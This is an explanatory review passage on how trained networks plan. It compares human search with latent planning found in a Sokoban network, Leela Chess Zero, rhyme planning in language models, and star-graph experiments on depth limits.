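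The researchers gave the network the ability to perform rollouts but no rule for when to use them. In training, it learned to use them on about 30% of its steps, mostly at the start of a trial and far from the goal. In the same task, 94 people also thought longest at those points. But people's thinking times correlated only weakly with the network's probability of starting a rollout (0.19), and more strongly with distance to the goal alone (0.27). Once the researchers accounted for distance, the network's correlation fell to 0.07, which was still above chance.

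The evidence that the network used its rollouts is much stronger. It needed fewer moves to return to the goal when the researchers made it perform more rollouts first, and this held up to at least 15 rollouts. Most of this benefit disappeared when they blocked the rollouts' results from reaching the network. The network also became more likely to take the first move it had imagined in a rollout if that rollout reached the goal, and less likely if it didn't.

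Something similar may happen in rats. While a rat rests in a maze, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, sometimes fire in the order they would if it were running along a path. When the path represented by this firing led to the goal, the rat was more likely to set off in that direction. The researchers couldn't control the rats' imagined paths as they could the network's, so the paths may reflect a decision the rat had already made.

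Because the researchers chose how the network would plan and it learned when to do so, the result does not show that training by itself leads networks to imagine the future as people do. The network's rollouts also follow one path at a time, whereas the four-in-a-row model compares the branches of a tree. The two models are plausible accounts of human planning in different tasks.

### Search trees in reasoning traces

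Reasoning models often write things like "if I play here, they must block there", which sounds like a person searching a tree of possible moves. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such text describes a search and whether that search determines the move. The study used four-in-a-row so that its results could be compared with those of van Opheusden and colleagues.

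They ran a tournament among 27 entrants, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, and had every pair play four games. They entered a few models twice, with different effort settings. Some companies release only summaries of their models' reasoning, so they analyzed only the 14 entrants whose full traces were available, such as DeepSeek-R1, Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. These produced 9,696 traces.

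GPT-5 converted each trace into a tree. The first level contains every move considered in the trace, the second contains the expected replies, and so on. To check the trees, a person converted 140 traces by hand. GPT-5's tree had the same maximum depth as the handmade one in 98.6% of cases and was identical in 75%. Most of the rest differed only slightly.

#### Depth and breadth

Models that wrote larger trees won more games. GPT-OSS-120B also wrote larger trees and won more often at high effort than at medium, with the same weights. The trees' average maximum depth ranged from 1.0 to 3.5 moves, with a mean of 1.8, compared with an estimated 4 to 6 for people.

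Breadth, the number of first moves a model considered, predicted its win rate. Depth did not predict win rate once the researchers accounted for breadth. The comparison could easily have missed a modest benefit of depth, because it had only 14 entrants and depth and breadth rose together.

#### Which parts of the tree predict the move?

The researchers then tried to predict each model's move from its tree. They evaluated positions with pattern counts, as van Opheusden and colleagues had done, and compared different rules for combining the values. The full-tree rule starts at the ends of the branches and works backwards by minimax, which means that it assumes each player picks the move that is best for them. The myopic rule looks only at the position right after each candidate move and ignores the rest of the tree. The discount rule mixes the two:

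V(s) = (1 − γ) × (value of s by its patterns) + γ × (value of the best continuation from s)

If γ is 0, this is the myopic rule, and if γ is 1, it is the full-tree rule. Suppose a model considers moves A and B. The position after A looks worth 5 and the position after B looks worth 3, but the opponent's best replies reduce these to −4 and 2. The probability of a move is proportional to e raised to the power of its value, which gives:

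| Rule | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5 | 3 | 88% |
| Discount, γ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Full-tree | −4 | 2 | 0.2% |

The myopic rule predicted moves better than the full-tree rule for all 13 entrants with enough data. The myopic rule alone predicted the move correctly in 1,236 cases, and the full-tree rule alone did so in 512. The best value of γ was close to 0 for every entrant. By contrast, van Opheusden and colleagues had found that a model with tree search predicted people's moves better than one without.

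The result might depend on the choice of patterns, so the researchers repeated the analysis with a more general set. The myopic rule still fitted better every time. γ was 0 for ten entrants, 0.21 and 0.23 for two others, and 0.44 for GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort. The last value suggests that deeper moves had some influence on that model.

A fourth rule scored every legal move without using the tree. It predicted the models' choices less accurately than the myopic rule, so the list of candidates in a trace helps to predict the choice. The list helped most for models that considered only a few moves, because choosing the candidates determines much of their decision. Models also won more when the fitted rule gave more weight to the opponent's threats.

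#### Deleting parts of the trace

To find out whether the text affected the choice, the researchers deleted paragraphs from the traces of three models and had each model choose again from what was left. The table gives the percentage of turns on which the move changed:

| What the researchers deleted | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The final decision and the longest discussion of a rejected move | 1.2 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
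| The final decision and the discussion of the chosen move | 32.0 | 38.8 | 60.2 |
| The same, but with paragraphs that mention only first moves put back | 4.1 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| The same, with paragraphs that mention only the opponent's replies also put back | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.4 |

The models clearly used what they had written about the chosen move. But putting back the paragraphs about first moves was almost enough to restore the original choice, and putting back the opponent's replies as well made little difference. Chen and colleagues conclude that the models write out deep look-ahead without acting on it.

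This test can miss the influence of deeper search. A paragraph such as "so this move is strong" mentions only a first move, but it may state a verdict that the model reached by searching several moves ahead. Putting the paragraph back would then restore the result of that search without the search itself. A stronger test would change an outcome deep in a line, for example from a win to a loss, and check whether the verdict and the move also changed.

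#### Is the trace the search?

The trees contain only what the models wrote. A model might also look ahead in its activations without writing anything, or write about moves that had no part in its decision, since traces are not always faithful. Some written trees may also be unsuitable for minimax. If a trace mentions a weak reply by the opponent but omits the strong one, minimax calculates a misleading value, and the myopic rule can do better than minimax partly for that reason.

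The comparison with people has a similar problem, because Chen and colleagues read the models' trees from text, whereas van Opheusden and colleagues inferred people's trees from their moves, using a model that may overestimate depth. If people had to write down everything they considered, their trees might look shallower too. The conclusion that human skill rests mainly on deeper search is also too strong, because better attention accounted for more of people's improvement than deeper search did.

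Collins and colleagues found that people who are new to a game seem to judge moves by their immediate results, as the models do. But the models also wrote out longer sequences of moves that apparently made little difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that people drop useless deliberation because it takes effort, while the models may have had no such pressure. Alternatively, the models may be right to ignore distant positions if they often predict those positions wrongly. The study covers one game and models from 2025 or earlier, so later models may search differently.

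### The dispute over whether language models can plan

For several years, researchers argued mainly about whether models could find plans that work, which is a separate question from whether they search as people do. In 2023, Karthik Valmeekam and colleagues introduced PlanBench, a set of planning problems in plain English. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) describes one of its tests, Mystery Blocksworld, which has the same structure as Blocksworld but new names for the objects and actions. A model that relies on familiar words should do much worse on Mystery Blocksworld than on the original. Early language models did badly even on ordinary Blocksworld.

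In 2024, Subbarao Kambhampati and colleagues argued that language models cannot plan by themselves but can help other programs plan. According to *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026), Kambhampati's group held that the models lacked an internal model of the world. Chen and colleagues write that the group also argued that a system that produces one token at a time can't search systematically and backtrack. In principle a model can do both, for instance by writing "that fails, go back" and continuing from an earlier state, but the argument was largely accurate for the models of the time.

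Performance has since changed dramatically. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, a study they have since updated with newer models, created 360 new problems in eight domains from an international planning competition. The largest Blocksworld problems had 477 blocks, while PlanBench's have at most five. The language models had no tools, and a separate program checked every plan. In a second version of each problem, random strings replaced all the meaningful names:

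| System | Problems solved | With random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the disguised domains from their structure, so it may have drawn on what it had learned about them in training. But in the four domains it did not recognise, it solved only seven fewer problems than before they were disguised. These results show that language models can find valid plans for hard problems. Specialised planners still need far less computing power and are much better at finding the shortest plan.

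Renaming also affects how much the models write. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, typically wrote 15,000 to 20,000 tokens to solve a Mystery Blocksworld problem, much more than for the ordinary version. A classical planner uses only the formal structure of a problem, so renaming makes no difference to it. The models must therefore solve these problems at least partly in another way.

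*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of reasoning that planning can require. One determines whether an action is possible and what it would change, and the other determines which states can be reached. Classical planners combine them in a single search. The paper argues that they are separate abilities in language models, in which case a high score on a set of problems may hide a weakness in one of them.

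A correct plan may not require search. Corrêa and colleagues read Gemini's reasoning on Blocksworld and found that it often put all the blocks on the table and then built the required stacks, a shortcut Bylander described in 1994. A person might do this too. With this method, a plan of several hundred steps shows that the model can keep track of a long sequence of actions, but not that it compared alternative futures.

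## What planning procedures have been found inside trained networks?

Researchers have found several planning procedures inside trained networks, and parts of them resemble human search. A small network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban builds paths from both ends, abandons blocked ones and chooses between alternatives. A chess network represents moves several turns ahead before it picks one, and some language models choose a rhyming word before they write the line that leads to it. These are all forms of latent planning, which takes place in a network's activations without any written steps. Unlike people, who mostly follow one line at a time, the networks often work on many squares or paths at once. Language models discover only short latent plans unless their training builds up to longer ones.

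### A network that plays Sokoban

Sokoban is a puzzle on a grid of floor and wall squares. The player moves up, down, left or right and has to push every box onto a target. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. If levels can be any size, Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, like the planning problems that Bylander studied.

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues used a 2019 design by Arthur Guez and colleagues to train a recurrent network of 1.29 million weights on levels with four boxes and a 10 × 10 grid. The network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for putting a box on a target. It lost 1 for taking a box off a target and 0.1 for every move. It received no search program and no examples of good play. Training adjusted its weights over the course of two billion moves to earn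 more points.

The network has three layers, which run three times before each move. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel is a grid with one activation for each square of the board. A layer updates each square by applying small filters, called kernels, to that square and its neighbours, using the same kernels everywhere on the board. Activations carry over from one move to the next, so the network doesn't have to start its plan again each time.

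#### Where the plan is

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, inspected all 96 channels and classified 59 as path channels. Each of the simplest ones stands for a direction. In a "push right" channel, a high activation on a square means that when a box is there, the player will push it right. If a box has to go down two squares and then right two squares, two squares have high activations in a "push down" channel and two in a "push right" channel.

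Short-term path channels cover roughly the next 10 moves, and long-term ones cover moves 10 to 50. The network can therefore plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times. After the first push, the network's representation of the second moves from the long-term channel to a short-term one.

To check that these channels hold the plan, the researchers erased what the channels had carried over from the previous move and let the network recompute their values from the current board. This lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. The number of channels doesn't explain the difference, because erasing a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the solve rate by 41.3%.

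They also edited the channels to make the player take a different action from the one the network was about to take. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases. Edits to the channels for the player's own path succeeded in only 53.2%, since those channels matter only when the player isn't pushing a box. A few other channels extract the next action from the plan, and edits to those succeeded about 99% of the time.

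This evidence avoids the main difficulty that Sutter and colleagues described with alignment maps. The researchers read the plan directly from single channels, correcting only for a shift of a square or two, so a complicated map can't have supplied the plan.

#### How the network builds it

Some kernels detect boxes and targets and start a short piece of path beside each. Other kernels then extend these pieces, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Suppose a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 8. The box needs a push to the right on each of squares 1 to 7. In simplified form, the "push right" channel would fill up like this:

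| Updates | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | → | | | | | | → |
| 1 | → | → | | | | → | → |
| 2 | → | → | → | | → | → | → |
| 3 | → | → | → | → | → | → | → |

The two ends meet after three updates. Extending the path from the box alone would take six.

Separate kernels handle turns by passing activation from one direction's channel to another's. They are weaker than the kernels for straight lines, so a path tends to continue straight until something blocks it.

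Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop a path from growing through them. The extension kernels also spread these negative values back along the path, which erases its last few steps. In one 20 × 20 level, a path growing backward from the target came to a fork, went straight on and eventually ran into a wall. The negative value there spread back towards the fork and weakened the path, which let the other branch grow until it met the path from the box. When the researchers forced the values at the wall to be positive, the network drew its path through the wall. In tests on moves from 512 levels, the same change prevented the erasure in 85% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 49% in short-term ones, where negative values also have other functions.

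When several routes are possible, the short-term channels for different directions suppress one another at each square until only the strongest stays active. In a level with two equally good routes, both appeared at first, but the slightly stronger one soon shut off the other. When the researchers cut the connections between the two channels, both routes stayed active.

Four other networks of the same design, trained from different random weights, developed the same kinds of channels and kernels. This is good evidence of convergence within this design, but a transformer might learn to play Sokoban in another way.

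#### Using the explanation to repair the network

An explanation of a network is more convincing if it leads to a repair. The original network fails on some large levels because activations fade as a path grows. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues therefore strengthened the weights that maintain and extend the path. They also replaced the output stage, which only fits 10 × 10 boards. The network then used the same procedure to solve a 40 × 40 version of the level with the fork, although it had trained only on 10 × 10 boards. They multiplied the weights by 1.4 according to the paper's main text, but by 1.2 according to its appendix, which reports that the plan got stuck in a loop at 1.4.

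#### Is it search?

A textbook search algorithm has four parts, and the network has a partial counterpart for each:

| Part | Textbook search | Sokoban network |
|---|---|---|
| States | Complete arrangements of the player and boxes | Directions of movement marked on a map |
| Transition model | Rules that give the state after each action | Kernels that shift activation to the next square, and negative values at obstacles |
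| What to explore next | Usually one state at a time, chosen by a score | All pieces of path at once, with straight lines favoured |
| Which plan to follow | The plan with the best value | The path with the strongest activation |

The last row is the most debatable. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their predicted outcomes and selecting the best. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not do this, because they could not find a value for each plan in its activations. Extra thinking time also didn't help more on levels where A\*, a standard search algorithm, has to examine more states. The later study found competing paths and treats the strength of a path's activation as something like a value.

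If it is a value, it leaves out the length of the path, although the network lost points for every move in training. The researchers showed this by starting the network with two half-drawn paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each needing two more squares to reach the target. The network chose the longer path. When they changed the longer path to need three more squares, the network chose the shorter one. So the network tends to follow whichever path it completes first. In normal play this is usually the shorter path, because it takes fewer updates to draw.

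The explanation is also incomplete. It doesn't cover how the network decides when to switch from one box to another, or why moving an obstacle slightly can unexpectedly change the plan.

#### Comparison with people

The Sokoban network discards poor options and chooses among the rest, as does van Opheusden and colleagues' model of people playing four-in-a-row. But that model extends one line of play at a time, while the network uses the whole map at once, and nobody has found a series of imagined boards inside it. Like the network, people can work backward from the goal, for instance when they solve a maze from the exit.

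The network may resemble people most closely in when it plans. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues found that it sometimes walks in circles before making a push it can't undo. Its plan changes 60% faster during these detours than at other times. Giving it six extra steps to think at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%. Jensen and colleagues' maze network also did most of its thinking early in a trial, as did the people they compared it with.

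### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero is a chess program that combines a neural network with a separate search program. Even without search, the network is a strong player, using one forward pass per position. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked whether the network looks ahead internally. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and 109 million weights, and it treats each of the 64 squares as a token.

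They used about 22,500 puzzles that this network solves and a weaker version doesn't. In one, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. If we count each player's turn as a move, the rook's is the third. The researchers found three kinds of evidence that the network represents this third move before it chooses the first:

- **Swapping activations.** They replaced the activations on one square with those from a slightly altered position. On the square where the third move lands, this could lower the probability of the right first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the unrelated squares would lower it only to about 37%.
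- **Cutting a connection.** One attention head often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's square. Removing this single connection, out of about 1.5 million attention values, had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to 18% or lower in more than a tenth of the puzzles.
- **Reading out the move.** A simple probe, which is a small model trained to extract information from activations, identified the third move's square with 92% accuracy. On a network with random weights, it managed 15%.

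The comparison with random weights matters here for the reason Sutter and colleagues' experiments showed. The study covered only one line of play per puzzle, so it could not show whether the network compares several lines.

#### Longer lines and alternatives

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the analysis to the fifth and seventh moves. Both affected the network's choice, but the seventh was hard to decode from the network and seems to be near the limit of how far ahead it looks. The attention head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from later moves if the moves form a similar pattern. This head matters most in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head is more active in other positions.

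Cruz also studied 609 puzzles in which the network was almost evenly split between two good first moves. Disturbing the activations for the third move of one line often made the network more likely to start the other line, as one would expect if it weighs the later consequences of both. But Cruz cautions that the results can't distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network that has seen millions of similar sacrifices might recognise the whole sequence as a unit, as an experienced player might.

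A person who looks ahead in chess has to consider how the opponent will reply. Probes can detect the opponent's moves in Leela's activations, but swapping activations on the squares where those moves land has little direct effect on Leela's choice of move. Jenner and colleagues suggest this may be because the reply is obvious in most of these puzzles.

#### Finding the move and not playing it

Even when the network finds the best move, it may choose another. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, it would have chosen the right move after some middle layer but chose a different one at the end. Nearly half of these puzzles lead to checkmate.

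The network still looked ahead in these puzzles, as the researchers got similar results when they repeated Jenner and colleagues' tests. The network can also estimate who will win, and in 97% of the puzzles it rated the position after the right move above the position after the move it chose. Most of the right moves were sacrifices, and the late layers favoured quieter, safer moves. When the researchers shifted the activations away from this preference, the network played the right move in 71.7% of the puzzles.

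A person who has seen a forced checkmate has little reason to play anything else. In Leela, however, look-ahead is one influence on the choice of move, and general heuristics about which moves usually work can outweigh it. So a researcher who finds a search-like procedure in a network still has to check how much it determines what the network does.

### Planning a rhyme

A language model produces one token at a time, but planning later tokens can help it write rhyming couplets. If it hasn't selected a rhyme early, it may write a line that has no natural rhyming ending.

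The Anthropic researchers who traced addition in Claude 3.5 Haiku also studied how it writes couplets. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) summarises the result. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A feature for "rabbit" helped produce the final word and shaped the words before it. Intervening on such features changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it.

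Hanna and Ameisen build their definition of latent planning on this example. The model must have an internal representation of a future word that meets two conditions:

- **Forward planning:** the representation causes the model to write that word later.
- **Backward planning:** it also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it.

Predicting a future word from a model's activations is not enough to show that the model planned it. If a model always wrote 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a probe could predict many of its future tokens even though the model would not have to plan.

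#### Small plans in Qwen-3

Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion weights, on very short plans. One prompt was "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural completion is "an accountant", so the model has to represent the noun in advance to choose "an" over the more common "a". The two smallest models always chose "a". The largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases where it was correct, and among the models in between, the larger ones did better.

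The models had features for the planned noun, such as "accountant". Switching these features off made "an" less likely. Making them five times stronger made "an" much more likely in cases where a model had got the article wrong, including in the mid-sized models.

The researchers tested whether this was a simple association between "accountant" and "an" rather than a plan. They strengthened the noun features but froze all the other features, so that the noun features could only affect the output directly. The effect became much weaker, which shows that the noun features work largely through other features, including ones that promote "a" or "an". The researchers also found the same kind of planning when a model had to choose between "is" and "are" before a number it had worked out, as in "Now there is 1". This matters because a model might treat "an accountant" as a single unit, but is less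 likely to treat "Now there is 1" that way.

In couplets, by contrast, the 14-billion-weight model usually started the second line with little planning, though it rhymed about 60% of the time. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the sound it had to match from the end of the first line. When the researchers replaced the features for that sound with those for another, the larger models often switched to the new rhyme, which is forward planning. But the words leading up to the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach, so the researchers found no good evidence of backward planning. The largest model did sometimes plan a short phrase, such as "in the night", a few words ahead.

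#### Size is not the only factor

Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared rhyming in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with up to 70 billion weights. They focused on the line break after the first line, where a model could settle on a rhyme before starting the second. Probes detected information about the coming rhyme there, more clearly in larger models. In ordinary prose, the probes predicted a token eight places ahead no better than word frequencies did.

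To test whether the models used this information, the researchers replaced the activations at the line break with those from a couplet with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, this produced the new rhyme in up to 63% of attempts, so that model did use an early plan. Five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. The same swap did almost nothing in Qwen3-32B or in Llama-3.1-70B, the largest model tested, although the probes had worked on them too. Those models kept using the last word of the first line instead of an early plan.

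A poet writing a couplet may choose a rhyme word such as "rabbit" first and build the line towards it, or start the line and look for a rhyme near the end. Claude 3.5 Haiku's procedure resembles the first method, and Qwen-3's mostly resembles the second. The researchers did not show either model comparing several complete lines, as a poet does when trying out and rejecting drafts. The plans they found are mostly for a single word or sound.

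### How many steps can a model plan silently?

Researchers can't control how many steps of planning a rhyme needs, so *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) uses a simpler task with a known number of steps. The task is based on a star graph, which has a central point and several branches of equal length. The model receives the centre, a target at the end of one branch and a shuffled list of the graph's connections. It has to name the first point after the centre on the way to the target.

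Suppose the centre is 5, the target is 8, and the connections are 9–4, 7–1, 5–2, 1–8, 2–9 and 5–7. Both 2 and 7 are next to the centre, and nothing about either shows which one leads to the target. Working backward, 8 connects to 1, 1 connects to 7, and 7 connects to the centre, so the answer is 7. This takes three steps, and longer branches take more.

Each model trained on branches of one length only, and learned just from the final answer. It had to respond in a single forward pass, without a chain of thought. The results were:

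- A transformer with eight layers and 1.6 million weights, trained from scratch, learned three-step problems and failed completely at four. Giving it 16 or 32 layers didn't help.
- Of the large language models that the researchers trained further, the best, Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, learned five-step problems and failed at six.
- GPT-5.4, which they could not train, reached five steps without examples and seven with three examples in the prompt.
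- Models that had learned five-step problems did better than chance on up to eight steps, although direct training on six, seven or eight steps had taught them nothing.
- When the training data included the backward path and the models wrote it out, the large models solved 20-step problems almost perfectly after about 20 training updates. The researchers tried nothing longer.

These limits are slightly generous, because a model passes at a given depth if it does detectably better than guessing with at least one number of branches. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved five-step problems with four or five branches but did no better than chance with two, three or ten. GPT-4o, however, was trained on only 100 examples to limit cost, so it might have solved deeper problems with more training. Xu and colleagues doubt this, because the open models also failed abruptly despite training on far more data.

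#### Why the limit is hard to pass

The training process helps explain the failures. The small transformer first learned to name any point next to the centre, which is right half the time when there are two branches. It then either jumped to almost perfect accuracy or began to memorise the training examples. Learning only part of the procedure earned no reward, because tracing most of the path and stopping too early still gives a wrong answer. The parity task with hidden digits was hard to learn for a similar reason.

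The models that succeeded seem to have learned to work backward from the target. In the small transformer, early layers attended to the target and later layers to points closer to the centre. When a trained Qwen2.5-7B failed on longer branches, 95% of its wrong answers were points on the correct branch, as if it had run out of layers or lost track of its position before reaching the centre.

#### The apparent conflict with earlier results

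*Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), by Abulhair Saparov and colleagues, seems to contradict these limits. According to Xu and colleagues, its small transformers planned at least 15 steps almost perfectly in one forward pass. The results differ because Saparov's team mixed short problems with long ones in the training data, so a network could learn a short search first and then extend it. Xu and colleagues deliberately removed this help.

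| Training | Steps written out? | Most steps reached |
|---|---|---|
| Small transformer, one length only | No | 3 |
| Large models, one length only | No | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, three examples in the prompt | No | 7 |
| Large models trained on five steps, tested on more | No | 8 |
| Small transformers, short and long problems mixed | No | At least 15 |
| Large models taught the backward path | Yes | 20, the most tested |

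The difference between the two studies is again one of expressivity versus learnability. The mixed training shows that a transformer can represent and carry out a long latent search, while the training on a single length shows that it often can't find that search from final answers alone. A further experiment by Xu and colleagues supports this distinction. They taught the small transformer to write out the backward path, then gradually removed the written steps from its training data. With two branches, it could then solve six-step problems without writing out the steps, twice its previous limit. With more branches it still failed beyond three steps, so a lack of capacity also played a part.

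Theoretical results support this. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that, in one construction, how far a transformer can look ahead grows exponentially with its number of layers. It also proves that training can find a basic two-layer version, given suitable examples and a fixed first layer. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) studies the task of deciding whether two points in a graph are connected. It proves that a simplified transformer with L layers can do this if no shortest path is longer than 3^L steps, which is 27 for three layers. The network learns the general method if most training graphs are within this limit. Harder training graphs can lead to a worse procedure, because if most are beyond the limit, the network learns a rule of thumb based on how many connections each point has.

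Training can also reward look-ahead directly. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, trained a model to run several extra internal steps before some of its tokens, and to predict one more future token with each step. This raised accuracy on full-size Sudoku puzzles from 12.5% to 35.5%, but on mazes only from 18.5% to 21.5%.

#### Two ways to follow a path

The backward method in Xu and colleagues' small transformer follows one path from the target to the centre, one connection at a time, much as a person would trace it with a finger.

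The networks in *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* learned to store, for every point in the graph, the set of points that can be reached from it, and to merge these sets from layer to layer. Suppose the graph contains the path A → B → C → D → E. After one merge, the network has stored that A reaches C and that C reaches E. A second merge combines these facts to show that A reaches E. Each merge can double the distance covered, so four merges are enough for 16 steps.

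A person tracing the same route would need 16 look-ups but only have to remember the current point, whereas the merging method needs a growing list for every point in the graph. As with finding the largest of 100 numbers, each method suits the solver that uses it. However, the networks had more difficulty learning to merge on larger graphs, and making the networks bigger did not help.
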